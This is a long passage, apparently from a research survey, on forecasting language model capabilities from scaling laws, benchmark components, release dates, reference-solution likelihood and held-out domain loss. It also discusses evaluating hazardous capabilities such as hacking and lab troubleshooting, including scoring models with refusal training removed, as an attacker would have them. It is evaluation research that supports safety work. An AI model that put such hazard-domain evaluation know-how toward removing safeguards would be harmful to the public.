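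The forecast should specify the further training, tools and token limit it assumes. Evaluators can test existing models at several token limits and check whether the score is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the true ceiling is unknown. Holding out the largest models to test the forecast will not reveal the effect of a training method that none of the models in the fit used. If a developer adopts a new method, the forecaster needs results from small models trained with it before extending the old curve.

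## Forecasts across model families from benchmark scores

Most outside forecasters cannot train a series of small models, but they can look up the benchmark scores of dozens of existing ones. Training compute is a poor way to compare those models, because developers differ in how well they use it. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 4.6 times as much compute to train as the smallest Llama 2 model but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for the Llama 2 model.

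Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They call the result an observational scaling law because it comes from observing existing models and needs no new training runs. They hypothesize that all model families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

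### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks included MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, along with two tests of identifying what a pronoun refers to, Winogrande in English and XWinograd in several languages.

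A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so the table contains a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis is a standard way to condense such a table. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on one benchmark and 30%, 50% and 70% on another. The scores lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, so one number, a model's position along the line, is enough to recover both of its scores. With eight benchmarks, each model is a point in eight dimensions. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. A model's score on a component is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores.

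In the real table, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third gives weight mainly to programming. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

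A forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate each existing model's scores on the three components, S1, S2 and S3.
2. Test those models on the target task and fit an S-shaped curve, accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−P)), where P = a + b1 × S1 + b2 × S2 + b3 × S3.
3. Run the eight benchmarks on a new model, calculate its components and read its accuracy on the target task off the curve.
4. Convert P into an amount of compute that is easier to interpret.

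For the last step, Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as a reference family. Among Llama 2 models, P is close to w × log10(C) + v, where C is training compute and w and v are constants. Solving for C gives

log10(equivalent compute) = (P − v)/w,

which is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model on that task. The table below applies their published formula for multiplying two-digit numbers to the benchmark scores they list for three models.

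| Model | Actual training compute | P | Predicted accuracy | Llama 2 equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.01 | 88% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10^23 | −0.70 | 33% | 4.9 × 10^22 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.94 | 72% | 2.7 × 10^23 |

Training BLOOM took 17 times as much compute as training Phi-2, so a forecast from compute would put BLOOM far ahead, but the formula puts Phi-2 ahead. Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on text written by another model, and the compute figure leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

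### Tests on stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the amount used for the smallest Llama 2 model. They then predicted the other 30 models' scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. Forecasts from the components were much more accurate than forecasts from training compute or model size.

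With so many models, the sudden jumps became smooth curves, some much steeper than others. The published formulas imply the following.

| Task | Llama 2 equivalent compute at 50% accuracy | Increase in compute needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4 × 10^22 | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1 × 10^23 | 95 times |
| Unscrambling words | 1 × 10^24 | 160 times |
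| Answering questions in Persian | 4 × 10^24 | 80 times |

A typical family has three to five models. If the next size up uses ten times the compute, one model can fail at subtraction and the next can do it almost perfectly, even though the underlying curve is smooth.

At the usual cut-off, many of the models in the fit already scored near 100% on the arithmetic tasks, so predicting the rest would have been trivial. Ruan and colleagues lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks, since it also involves arithmetic. This made the test harder, but they could choose a suitable cut-off only because they already had the scores. A forecaster with today's models does not know how close they are to the steep part of the curve. To check that the result did not depend on one choice, the researchers varied the cut-off on the four tasks, splitting the models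 by compute and then by accuracy. In seven of the eight comparisons, the three components gave much lower overall error than compute or model size.

The forecast still required some of the weaker models to do better than chance. Few of them did on the Persian questions, and the confidence interval there was wide. The forecast for transliteration with the phonetic alphabet did not follow the true trend closely, possibly because none of the benchmarks tested a similar skill. Forecasts of a specialised dangerous capability, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, could be inaccurate for the same reason.

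Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well for the four emergent tasks but were somewhat off for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning. This is better evidence than the original test, because the researchers could not adjust their method to suit models that did not yet exist. But they still calculated the forecasts from the new models' own benchmark scores. The check therefore showed that the relationship between the benchmarks and the tasks lasted for four months, but it did not test whether they could predict in May how good the September models would be.

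They also tried the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks whose tasks require a model to take a series of actions. They used models with further training, including commercial ones whose compute is secret. They held out the best-scoring 10% of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, and predicted their scores accurately from much weaker models. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, which makes sense because many agent tasks involve writing code. However, a test on one or two kinds of model is weak evidence, and when they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

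The same method can show how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. For GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores with step-by-step reasoning and another to scores without it. Based on these curves, a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 operations would solve 7% of the problems without step-by-step reasoning and 19% with it. At 10^24 operations, it would solve 18% and 64%. An evaluator who tested models only without step-by-step reasoning would see much slower improvement.

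### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

An observational scaling law needs a model's benchmark scores, so someone must already have trained and tested that model. An evaluator could still use the law to estimate a new model's score on an expensive test from its scores on a few cheap ones. But to forecast next year's models, the evaluator has to forecast their component scores first.

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to do this from a model's planned size and training data. They assume that a family's level of each underlying skill is

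skill = a + b1 × log N + b2 × log D + b3 × log N × log D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The three b values are the same for every family, and only a, the family's efficiency, differs. One small model from a new family is therefore enough to estimate a, and the formula then gives the skills of a larger model that does not exist yet. A second set of curves converts the skills into benchmark scores.

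Polo and colleagues used 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They held out one family at a time, except for its smallest model, and predicted its larger models' scores. The errors were similar to or lower than those of rival methods, including a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that forecast its components from compute. Polo and colleagues also predicted the HumanEval scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models fairly well without using any of those models' results.

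Their formula assumes that a developer trains the small and large models in a family in the same way. If the large model gets much more reinforcement learning, its efficiency will be higher than predicted from the small model. In Polo and colleagues' data, instruction tuning changed instruction-following skill far more than model size or training tokens did. Their most accurate version also uses a small neural network to learn the curves that map skills to scores, and they warn that it may not extrapolate to models very different from those it was fitted to. For AgentBench, they had to drop the family term to avoid overfitting.

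### From a release date to a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting the benchmark scores of the best model available at a given time. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts a measure of general ability. That measure is either the first principal component of models' scores across benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

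They tested the methods on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next, counting errors only for models that set a new record when released. The typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
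| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date doesn't directly affect how good a model is, but it reflects both better training methods and growing compute, which may be why it did better in two of the three rows. The errors were measured on few models because record-setting models are rare. Some test periods also lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

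Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo rating method for their real forecasts, although it was only the second most accurate, because nearly all leading models have a rating while many lack the benchmark scores needed for the component. But Elo ratings measure a model's strength relative to the other models on the site, so the meaning of a rating can change as new models join.

One of the target benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects in which a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with simple tools and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62%. They therefore made one forecast for ordinary use and another for the best elicitation, meaning the most effective published tools and prompts. The forecasts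 for the beginning of 2026 are 55% and 85% in the paper's introduction, but 54% and 87% in its abstract and results.

The best-elicitation forecast was about five points too high for January 2026 and about a month early in predicting when the best systems would reach 90%, which is very good for a prediction made a year ahead. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Tops Coding Benchmarks, Beats GPT-5.1* (2025). The record had not risen by February 2026, for which There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a best score of 80.8%. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted that the best systems would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In April, the leaderboard site insidejob.pages.dev (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, though Anthropic had not yet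 released that model generally.

The ordinary forecast, that models would reach 90% in January 2028, was much worse. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 by 1 September 2026, using a simple agent program called Mini-SWE-agent. Although that program is not identical to the setup Pimpale and colleagues used, the forecast was at least 16 months late.

The forecasters had warned that this might happen. Most of the models in their fit came from a period when progress depended mainly on pretraining, and newer models were learning to use long chains of reasoning. In Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of the team said they considered the estimates too conservative. The best-elicitation forecast may have done better because its data included public systems that already made up for some of the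 older models' weaknesses. With only one benchmark, luck could also explain part of the difference.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified may also overstate what the models can do. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it over concerns that the problems had leaked into training data. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.9% on SWE-rebench, a similar benchmark, compared with 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The problems are different and may be harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of any leak. But Pimpale and colleagues' success in forecasting scores on SWE-bench Verified does not mean they would have forecast those on SWE-rebench.

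They also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that comes closer to measuring a dangerous capability. They predicted 55% for ordinary use and 66% for the best elicitation by January 2026, and 90% for the best elicitation by December 2026. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, at around the same time, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

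### What the components measure

In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which appeared online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) accepts that benchmark scores can be used to estimate a model's abilities, but argues that this method confuses those abilities with the model's size. Kearns borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology, where it means that a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. If mathematical ability exists, scores on two mathematics tests should be more closely related to each other than to scores on a history test.

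In a thesis, Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variation. The logarithm of model size typically accounted for about half of the differences between models on that component, and Kearns concludes that the component is mostly a proxy for size. Kearns also notes that principal component analysis does not model measurement error, so if a confusing question format lowers some models' scores, the method treats that effect as part of their ability.

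Kearns's alternative gives each task its own error term and lets model size influence the abilities directly. To compare the approaches, Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted each method to the 80% of models that did worst on it and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

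The last figure also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that the components are only a stand-in for size, because they predict much better than size does. It may not matter much for forecasting that they also reflect size, since Ruan and colleagues deliberately convert them into equivalent compute.

The criticism is more damaging to the idea that a formula's weights reveal which skills a task needs. Ruan and colleagues' formula for three-digit subtraction puts its largest weight on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, and a negative weight on Winogrande, the English one. When a model's predicted accuracy is near 50%, an extra point on XWinograd raises the forecast by about 8.5 points, and an extra point on Winogrande lowers it by about 2. Resolving pronouns in several languages is unlikely to help a model subtract. The weights probably reflect differences between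 the model families in the fit, and the formula could forecast badly for a new family trained on a different mixture of text. It would also turn a small error in one benchmark score into a large error in the forecast.

### Composite indices when progress speeds up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a widely used attempt to put all models on a single scale by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models tested on more than one. A model gets a higher index if it does well on the harder benchmarks. The index allows comparisons over long periods, even though Epoch AI finds that a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years.

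For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value back into an expected score. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. GPT-5 nano at its high setting has an index of 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, so on some benchmarks, models only three index points apart can have very different scores.

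To forecast a future score, a forecaster extends the index's trend over time and then uses the benchmark's curve to convert the projected index into a score. If progress speeds up, the first step fails, but the second may still work. Suppose that the index is 150 today and has been rising by 10 points a year, that models with an index of 160 score 50% on some test, and that each point adds 0.15 to the exponent of the curve. The forecaster would expect a score of 50% in a year. If the index rises by 20 points instead, the score will be 82%. The forecast was wrong about when the index would reach 160, but the curve was right, so the forecaster can correct the prediction as soon as the new model has an index value.

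The second step can also fail if the extra progress is uneven. If a new training method improved mathematics and coding a great deal and other skills very little, the index would rise by something in between, and the old curves would give forecasts that are too low for coding and too high for the other skills. A single number cannot represent such differences. For example, most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Whether people or models rank higher on a single scale depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes.

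A forecaster can watch for this by recording how much each new model's score on each benchmark differs from the score its index implies. If several new models score above the curve on hacking tests but not elsewhere, the old curve for those tests is out of date, even if the index is still on trend.

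## Likelihood of reference solutions in open-ended tasks

A forecast from benchmark scores needs at least a few models that already do better than chance on the target task. On an open-ended task, such as writing a program or designing an experiment, every available model may fail. An evaluator with a reference solution can still use teacher forcing to measure the probability each model assigns to that solution. But models usually succeed by writing solutions of their own, so the evaluator has to work out how this probability relates to the chance of producing any valid solution.

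### One solution among many

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the chance that a model's response passes a check as a sum over responses:

P(success) = Σ p(s), over every response s that passes.

No term in the sum can be negative, so if the reference solution passes,

P(success) ≥ p(reference).

The bound holds exactly if the evaluator uses the same sampling settings the model will use to answer, but it is extremely loose for long texts.

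Suppose the reference is a 200-token program that sorts a list of names, and a model gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole program is then 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^−10. The same model might still write a working program half the time, in which case the reference would account for about one in 700 million of the model's successes.

Harmless choices can make a reference solution unlikely even for a model that always passes the task. If a program has twenty places where the programmer can choose between two equally good options, such as two names for a variable, there are about a million correct versions. A model that chooses among them at random passes every time, but gives the reference a probability of about one in a million.

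Likelihood is more useful when the exact text matters. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses it to calculate how many attempts a user would need to make a model reproduce a passage of its training text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an extreme case, a text with a probability of 10^−21. At a thousand attempts per second, a user would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even in this field, researchers who also count copies with up to five changed tokens can compute only a lower bound on the probability, and a working program may differ from the reference in every line.

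The inequality can also be written as an equation:

p(reference) = P(success) × the reference's share of all successes.

If a new model gives the reference solution 100 times the probability that an older model did, it may succeed 100 times as often, or it may succeed exactly as often as the older model but in a style closer to the reference. The likelihood can forecast success only if the reference's share of the total probability of correct solutions stays roughly steady between models, or changes in a way the forecaster can predict.

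Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, measured how models' responses were spread across valid answers by having each model answer logic puzzles 32 times each. They knew every valid answer to each puzzle. On puzzles with six valid answers, a model's most common answer made up 58% to 72% of its valid responses, whereas an even choice among the six would have put the most common answer at about 26%. The models could also produce the other answers. When Hou and Tang added clues that ruled out every answer but one, the models gave that answer 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before. The clues also made the puzzles easier, so this does not prove that the models had considered those answers on the original puzzles.

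The favourite answer also depended on the prompt. Hou and Tang predicted which answer the model would favour if the prompt listed the possible values in reverse order, and reversing them raised that answer's share by 42 to 49 percentage points. Changing the prompt could therefore greatly change the likelihood of a reference solution without making the puzzle easier or harder.

An evaluator could try to add up the probabilities of many solutions instead of relying on one. Wadhwa and colleagues' program, BEAVER, does this by building possible responses token by token, always extending the most probable unfinished one. The total probability of the responses that have passed is a lower bound on the probability of success, and one minus the total probability of those that have failed is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops. On tests for leaked private data, insecure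 code and toxic text, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget.

But BEAVER needs an automatic check, and its bounds will probably stay far apart on long solutions. In the sorting example, it would have to find about 700 million programs as probable as the reference to account for a success rate of 50%.

### Averages, weights and ranks

Researchers tend to convert the likelihood of a reference solution into a score for comparing models, rather than read it as a chance of success. The simplest method is to divide the total loss on the reference by its number of tokens. A 200-token sorting program with a total loss of 21 nats has an average loss of 0.105 nats per token, and a program twice as long with equally predictable tokens would have the same average. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses the loss on the reference answer given the question,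 and includes the reasoning steps in the reference because the loss on a single answer letter is unstable.

A plain average over tokens gives a variable's name as much weight as the step that makes a program work. In the invented example below, two models read parts of a program that averages a list of numbers. The reference calls its running total "acc", a name that neither model favours.

| Token in the reference | Stronger model | Weaker model |
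|---|---|---|
| acc (name of the running total) | 0.02, ranked 4th | 0.15, ranked 2nd |
| = | 0.95, ranked 1st | 0.95, ranked 1st |
| / (divides the total) | 0.70, ranked 1st | 0.10, ranked 3rd |
| len (counts the numbers) | 0.80, ranked 1st | 0.80, ranked 1st |
| Average loss | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Average loss with a tenth of the weight on the name | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Tokens ranked first | 75% | 50% |

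The weaker model would probably leave out the division, but its average loss is slightly better because it happens to give the name a higher probability. Putting less weight on the name reverses the order. Counting how often the reference's token is the model's first choice also reverses it, because a very improbable token then counts as one miss, however improbable it is.

Both remedies require deciding which tokens matter. A person can do this by eye in a four-token example, but an evaluator with hundreds of long solutions needs a rule.

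### DataDecide and rBridge

Researchers developed most of these methods to help choose training data. A company deciding between several collections of text, or corpora, would like to test them on small models, but small models fail many of the tasks that matter.

Magnusson and colleagues tested this approach with their DataDecide models, trained on 25 corpora. They measured decision accuracy, which is how often small models' scores correctly predict which of two corpora is better, as judged by the success of billion-parameter models. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fit scaling laws to models of several sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

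HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of programming exercises, were too hard for the small models, and choosing a corpus by pass rate was little better than chance. When Magnusson and colleagues used the likelihood of the reference programs instead, decision accuracy rose to about 80%. The models in such a test can use as little as 0.01% of the target model's compute. Part of this improvement may arise because some of the corpora contain much more code than others, and a model trained on more code will both assign higher likelihood to the reference programs and write better programs.

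The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where decisions about which larger model would solve more problems stayed close to chance. The small models' likelihoods did predict the larger models' likelihoods, with decision accuracy above 80%. Models with a billion parameters may solve so few mathematics problems that their ranking is mostly noise. The likelihood of a reference solution may also be a poor measure of mathematical skill at this size, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

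Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* that the likelihood of a reference was a noisy signal when its wording was unlike the models' training text. One earlier set of references contained phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which rarely appear in ordinary text. When Koh and colleagues replaced the benchmarks' own answers with step-by-step solutions written by a strong model, a small model's average loss on the references fell by 75%.

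Their method, rBridge, also weights each token by the strong model's confidence in it:

score for a token = −ln p(token) × w,

where p is the small model's probability and w is the strong model's probability for the same piece of text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Tokens on which the strong model itself saw several good options, such as a choice of phrasing, get a low weight. The two models may split words differently, so Koh and colleagues calculate the weights letter by letter and average them within each token.

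They tested how well measurements on a 1-billion-parameter model predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on six benchmarks. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Measurement on the small model | Average error, six benchmarks | Error on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Loss on the strong model's solutions | 1.5 | 2.0 |
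| The same loss, weighted by rBridge | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement came from better reference texts, and the weights added little. On HumanEval, the only one of the six benchmarks that asks for a program, every version of the loss did about equally well.

The test was also easier than forecasting a new ability, because fitting the curve required the large model's scores at other stages of its training. Each data point paired the two models after they had trained on the same amount of text, and the researchers fitted a curve to most of the pairs and predicted the rest. When they applied the fitted curves to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a different corpus, the errors were at most 1.4 points on four benchmarks but 9.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

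### Eighty measurements from one reading

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, went further from the likelihood. They had each model read an expert's solution once, without writing anything, and took ten measurements at every token. These included the loss, the rank of the expert's token, whether it was among the model's top one, two, three or five choices, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. They averaged each measurement in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens or on tokens where the model was uncertain. Ten measurements and eight weightings give 80 metrics, each of the form

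Σ (weight × measurement) / Σ weight,

where the sums run over the tokens of the solution. They used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it. They also kept solutions that reached a wrong answer, to imitate an imperfect expert.

Their method needs only the expert's text, while rBridge also needs the expert model's probabilities. The expert could therefore be a person, or a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. In the experiments, however, the experts were all openly available language models.

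#### Ranking models

In the first experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and competitive programming. To find out whether the metrics would work on a benchmark for which the evaluator has no scores, they chose or fitted the metrics using 60% of the models' scores on four benchmarks, then tested the ranking of all 18 models on the other two. They repeated this for every possible pair of held-out benchmarks and many samples of models.

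| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One metric | 0.54 |
| A combination of three metrics | 0.78 |
| A weighted sum of all 80 metrics | 0.81 |

The plain average loss on the experts' solutions predicted the models' scores particularly poorly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its correlation with those scores had a magnitude of only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the loss on web text. The average loss gives the lower bound on success, but it was of little use for comparing models from different families. The useful information was in how the models' predictions varied from token to token.

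When the researchers allowed only one metric, they most often selected the share of tokens on which the model's first choice matched the expert's, with extra weight on rare tokens. Almost every model predicts common words and punctuation well, so rare tokens, such as technical terms and key quantities, better distinguish good models from bad ones. Combinations of three metrics often included a measure of the model's uncertainty that does not depend on which token the expert wrote. Such a score can rank models well, but it no longer sets any limit on the chance of success.

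There are two reasons to treat the 0.81 with some caution. Half of the 18 models come from Alibaba's Qwen3 series or are built on it, and one of the three experts was also a Qwen3 model, so a similar writing style may have helped some models. The comparison also did not include a ranking by parameter count, which might have done fairly well because six of the models are Qwen3 models of different sizes and the larger ones probably score higher on most tests.

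#### Ranking training corpora

Patel and colleagues then ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora. Their best metric was how often the expert's token was among a model's top five choices, with more weight on common tokens. With models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's training compute, it identified the better of two corpora more than 85% of the time. Matching that accuracy by comparing small models' benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

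With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so 85% accuracy means about 45 wrong decisions, many of them probably between corpora of similar quality. The researchers picked this metric out of the 80 after seeing the results, so one chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The experiment shows that reference solutions can help predict ordinary benchmark scores with little compute, but its target was the average score on ten multiple-choice tests, and it did not test open-ended tasks.

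### Limits of the rankings

No single metric worked in every case. The best metric for ranking models gave more weight to rare tokens, while the best for ranking corpora gave more weight to common ones. Patel and colleagues therefore needed known scores on related benchmarks to choose their metrics. With scores on only one related benchmark, the correlation for combinations of three metrics fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had scores.

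The same ranking can also fit very different success rates. Three models that succeed on 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of attempts have the same ranking as three that succeed on 10%, 50% and 90%. If a new model ranks above all earlier ones on a task that none of them could do, the evaluator knows that it is probably closer to success, but not whether it will succeed once in ten attempts or once in a million. To convert the score into a rate, the evaluator would have to fit a curve to models that sometimes succeed, and reference solutions were supposed to remove the need for such models. Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy rather than rankings within one model's training run, but on multiple-choice tests.

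They did not test agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions and responds to their results. A reference solution is harder to use there, because a different first action may lead to a situation that the reference does not cover.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) measured the log-likelihood that 100 openly available models assigned to the actions in 500 recorded runs of ALFWorld, a simulated household where a model does chores through text commands. Predictions based on a model's average log-likelihood had a correlation of only 0.20 with its actual success rate, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on its number of parameters. The researchers then identified the actions to which each model assigned a higher or lower likelihood than its own average, and predicted its success from the success rates of the models with the most similar pattern. These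 predictions had a correlation of 0.88. The same method, still using the ALFWorld recordings, reached 0.76 on text adventure games but only 0.28 on tasks involving web pages, where model size was a better predictor.

Patterns of likelihood can therefore help predict agents' success even when the average likelihood does not. But each prediction relied on the known success rates of 99 other models, so the method could not predict a first success on a task that all of them fail.

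### Applying the method to hazardous tasks

Patel and colleagues, Koh and colleagues, and Magnusson and colleagues all used harmless benchmarks. None of them tested whether the likelihood of a reference solution, or any metric taken from one, predicts success on a hazardous open-ended task, so its accuracy there is unknown. An evaluator who wanted to try would need:

1. Reference solutions for a set of hazardous tasks, preferably several per task that use different methods.
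2. The model's probabilities for every token of those solutions.
3. Harmless tasks of a similar kind on which models' scores differ, to choose the metrics and weights.
4. Success rates on the hazardous tasks from at least a few models, to turn a ranking into a rate.

Developers can get the probabilities for their own models, but outside evaluators often cannot, because many companies' interfaces do not report the probability of text that the user supplies. Fujikawa and colleagues had to limit their study to open models for this reason. The fourth item may not exist for a capability that no model has shown, and without it an evaluator can say only that one model looks closer to success than another.

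#### References that are dangerous themselves

A complete and correct solution to a hazardous task is a set of instructions for carrying it out, so a leak could cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent. Evaluators would have to store the solutions and run the models on secure computers, and limit who could read the solutions. Using several solutions per task would make the measurement less dependent on one person's style, but would also give evaluators more dangerous documents to protect.

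Keeping the references secret would also make errors harder to find. Because Magnusson and colleagues released their models and test results, Koh and colleagues and then Patel and colleagues could compare their own methods on the same 25 corpora. Outside researchers could not check a forecast from secret references in this way.

Researchers get most of their references for harmless benchmarks from strong language models. A model that could write a correct solution to a hazardous task would already have the capability, so its solution would come too late to warn about that model. The solution could still help estimate when smaller or openly available models will catch up. To get a warning before any model succeeds, evaluators would need human experts to write the references, and few people have the necessary knowledge.

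Experts also make mistakes, and evaluators may be unable to check a solution without carrying it out. Including some wrong solutions did not seem to matter much in the benchmark experiments, where Koh and colleagues got little improvement from removing them. But those were mistakes by strong models on questions they mostly answered correctly, and an untested laboratory procedure may contain a more serious error.

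#### Wording and post-training style

An expert's notes may use abbreviations, skip obvious steps or follow one laboratory's conventions, and a model could assign them a low probability even if it understood the subject. In the 200-token example, an unfamiliar style that added 0.05 nats to the loss on each token would make the text about 22,000 times less likely, with no change in the model's ability. Koh and colleagues' results suggest rewriting the references in ordinary continuous prose. An evaluator could also have several people write the same solution in their own words. If the metrics changed as much between these versions as between models, the ranking of models would be unreliable.

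Post-training also teaches models to begin with a summary, use headings or reason at length before answering, which makes a reference without these features less probable. The combined metrics still ranked Patel and colleagues' 18 models well, even though the models had gone through six kinds of post-training. However, the questions were harmless and so unlikely to prompt refusals.

Companies train their models to refuse hazardous requests, so a model may put almost all of its probability on beginning its answer with a refusal. If the reference's first token then has a probability of one in a million, that token alone adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, or an average of 0.07 per token over a 200-token solution. A later model with stronger refusal training could therefore look less capable than an earlier one. Leaving out the first few tokens would remove part of the effect, but the model may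 also give the rest of the solution a lower probability. It is best to measure a version of the model without refusal training, which is also closer to what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards from an open model.

The likelihood of a reference solution can also overstate a model's ability. If the reference resembles published text, the model may have memorised passages from it, and a high likelihood would then be weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind. The likelihood would still be a lower bound on the success rate for that one task, because a model that gives a correct solution a probability of 1% will write it about once in every hundred attempts, whether or not it memorised it. A tiny probability doesn't imply a low success rate, since the model may have many other ways to succeed.

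## Held-out loss on text from a hazardous domain

A reference solution to a hazardous task is hard to write and dangerous to store, but ordinary specialist text avoids both problems. An evaluator could collect a fixed set of virology papers or computer-security articles, keep them out of the training data, and measure each new model's average loss on them. If the loss kept falling, models would seem to be learning the field, even if they still failed every test of it.

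Held-out loss is much less noisy than a score on a short test. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of only 0.003. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the real error is somewhat larger. Held-out loss also works for models that are too weak to test in other ways. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the medical knowledge of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Medical exams gave no useful signal for the smaller models, but the loss on medical articles did.

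### Predicting one loss from another

A developer planning a large model usually has a forecast of its loss on general text. Loss-to-loss prediction turns this into a forecast for another kind of text. Suppose that both losses follow the usual power law with a floor:

general loss = E0 + c0/C^g0

domain loss = E1 + c1/C^g1

Solving the first equation for the training compute, C, and substituting it into the second gives

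domain loss = E1 + K × (general loss − E0)^κ,

where κ is g1/g0 and K is another constant. This is called a shifted power law. If κ is 1, the two losses approach their floors in step. If κ is 1.5, the domain loss has already covered 65% of the distance to its floor when the general loss has covered half, so later gains are smaller. If κ is 0.7, it has covered only 38%, and most of the improvement is still to come.

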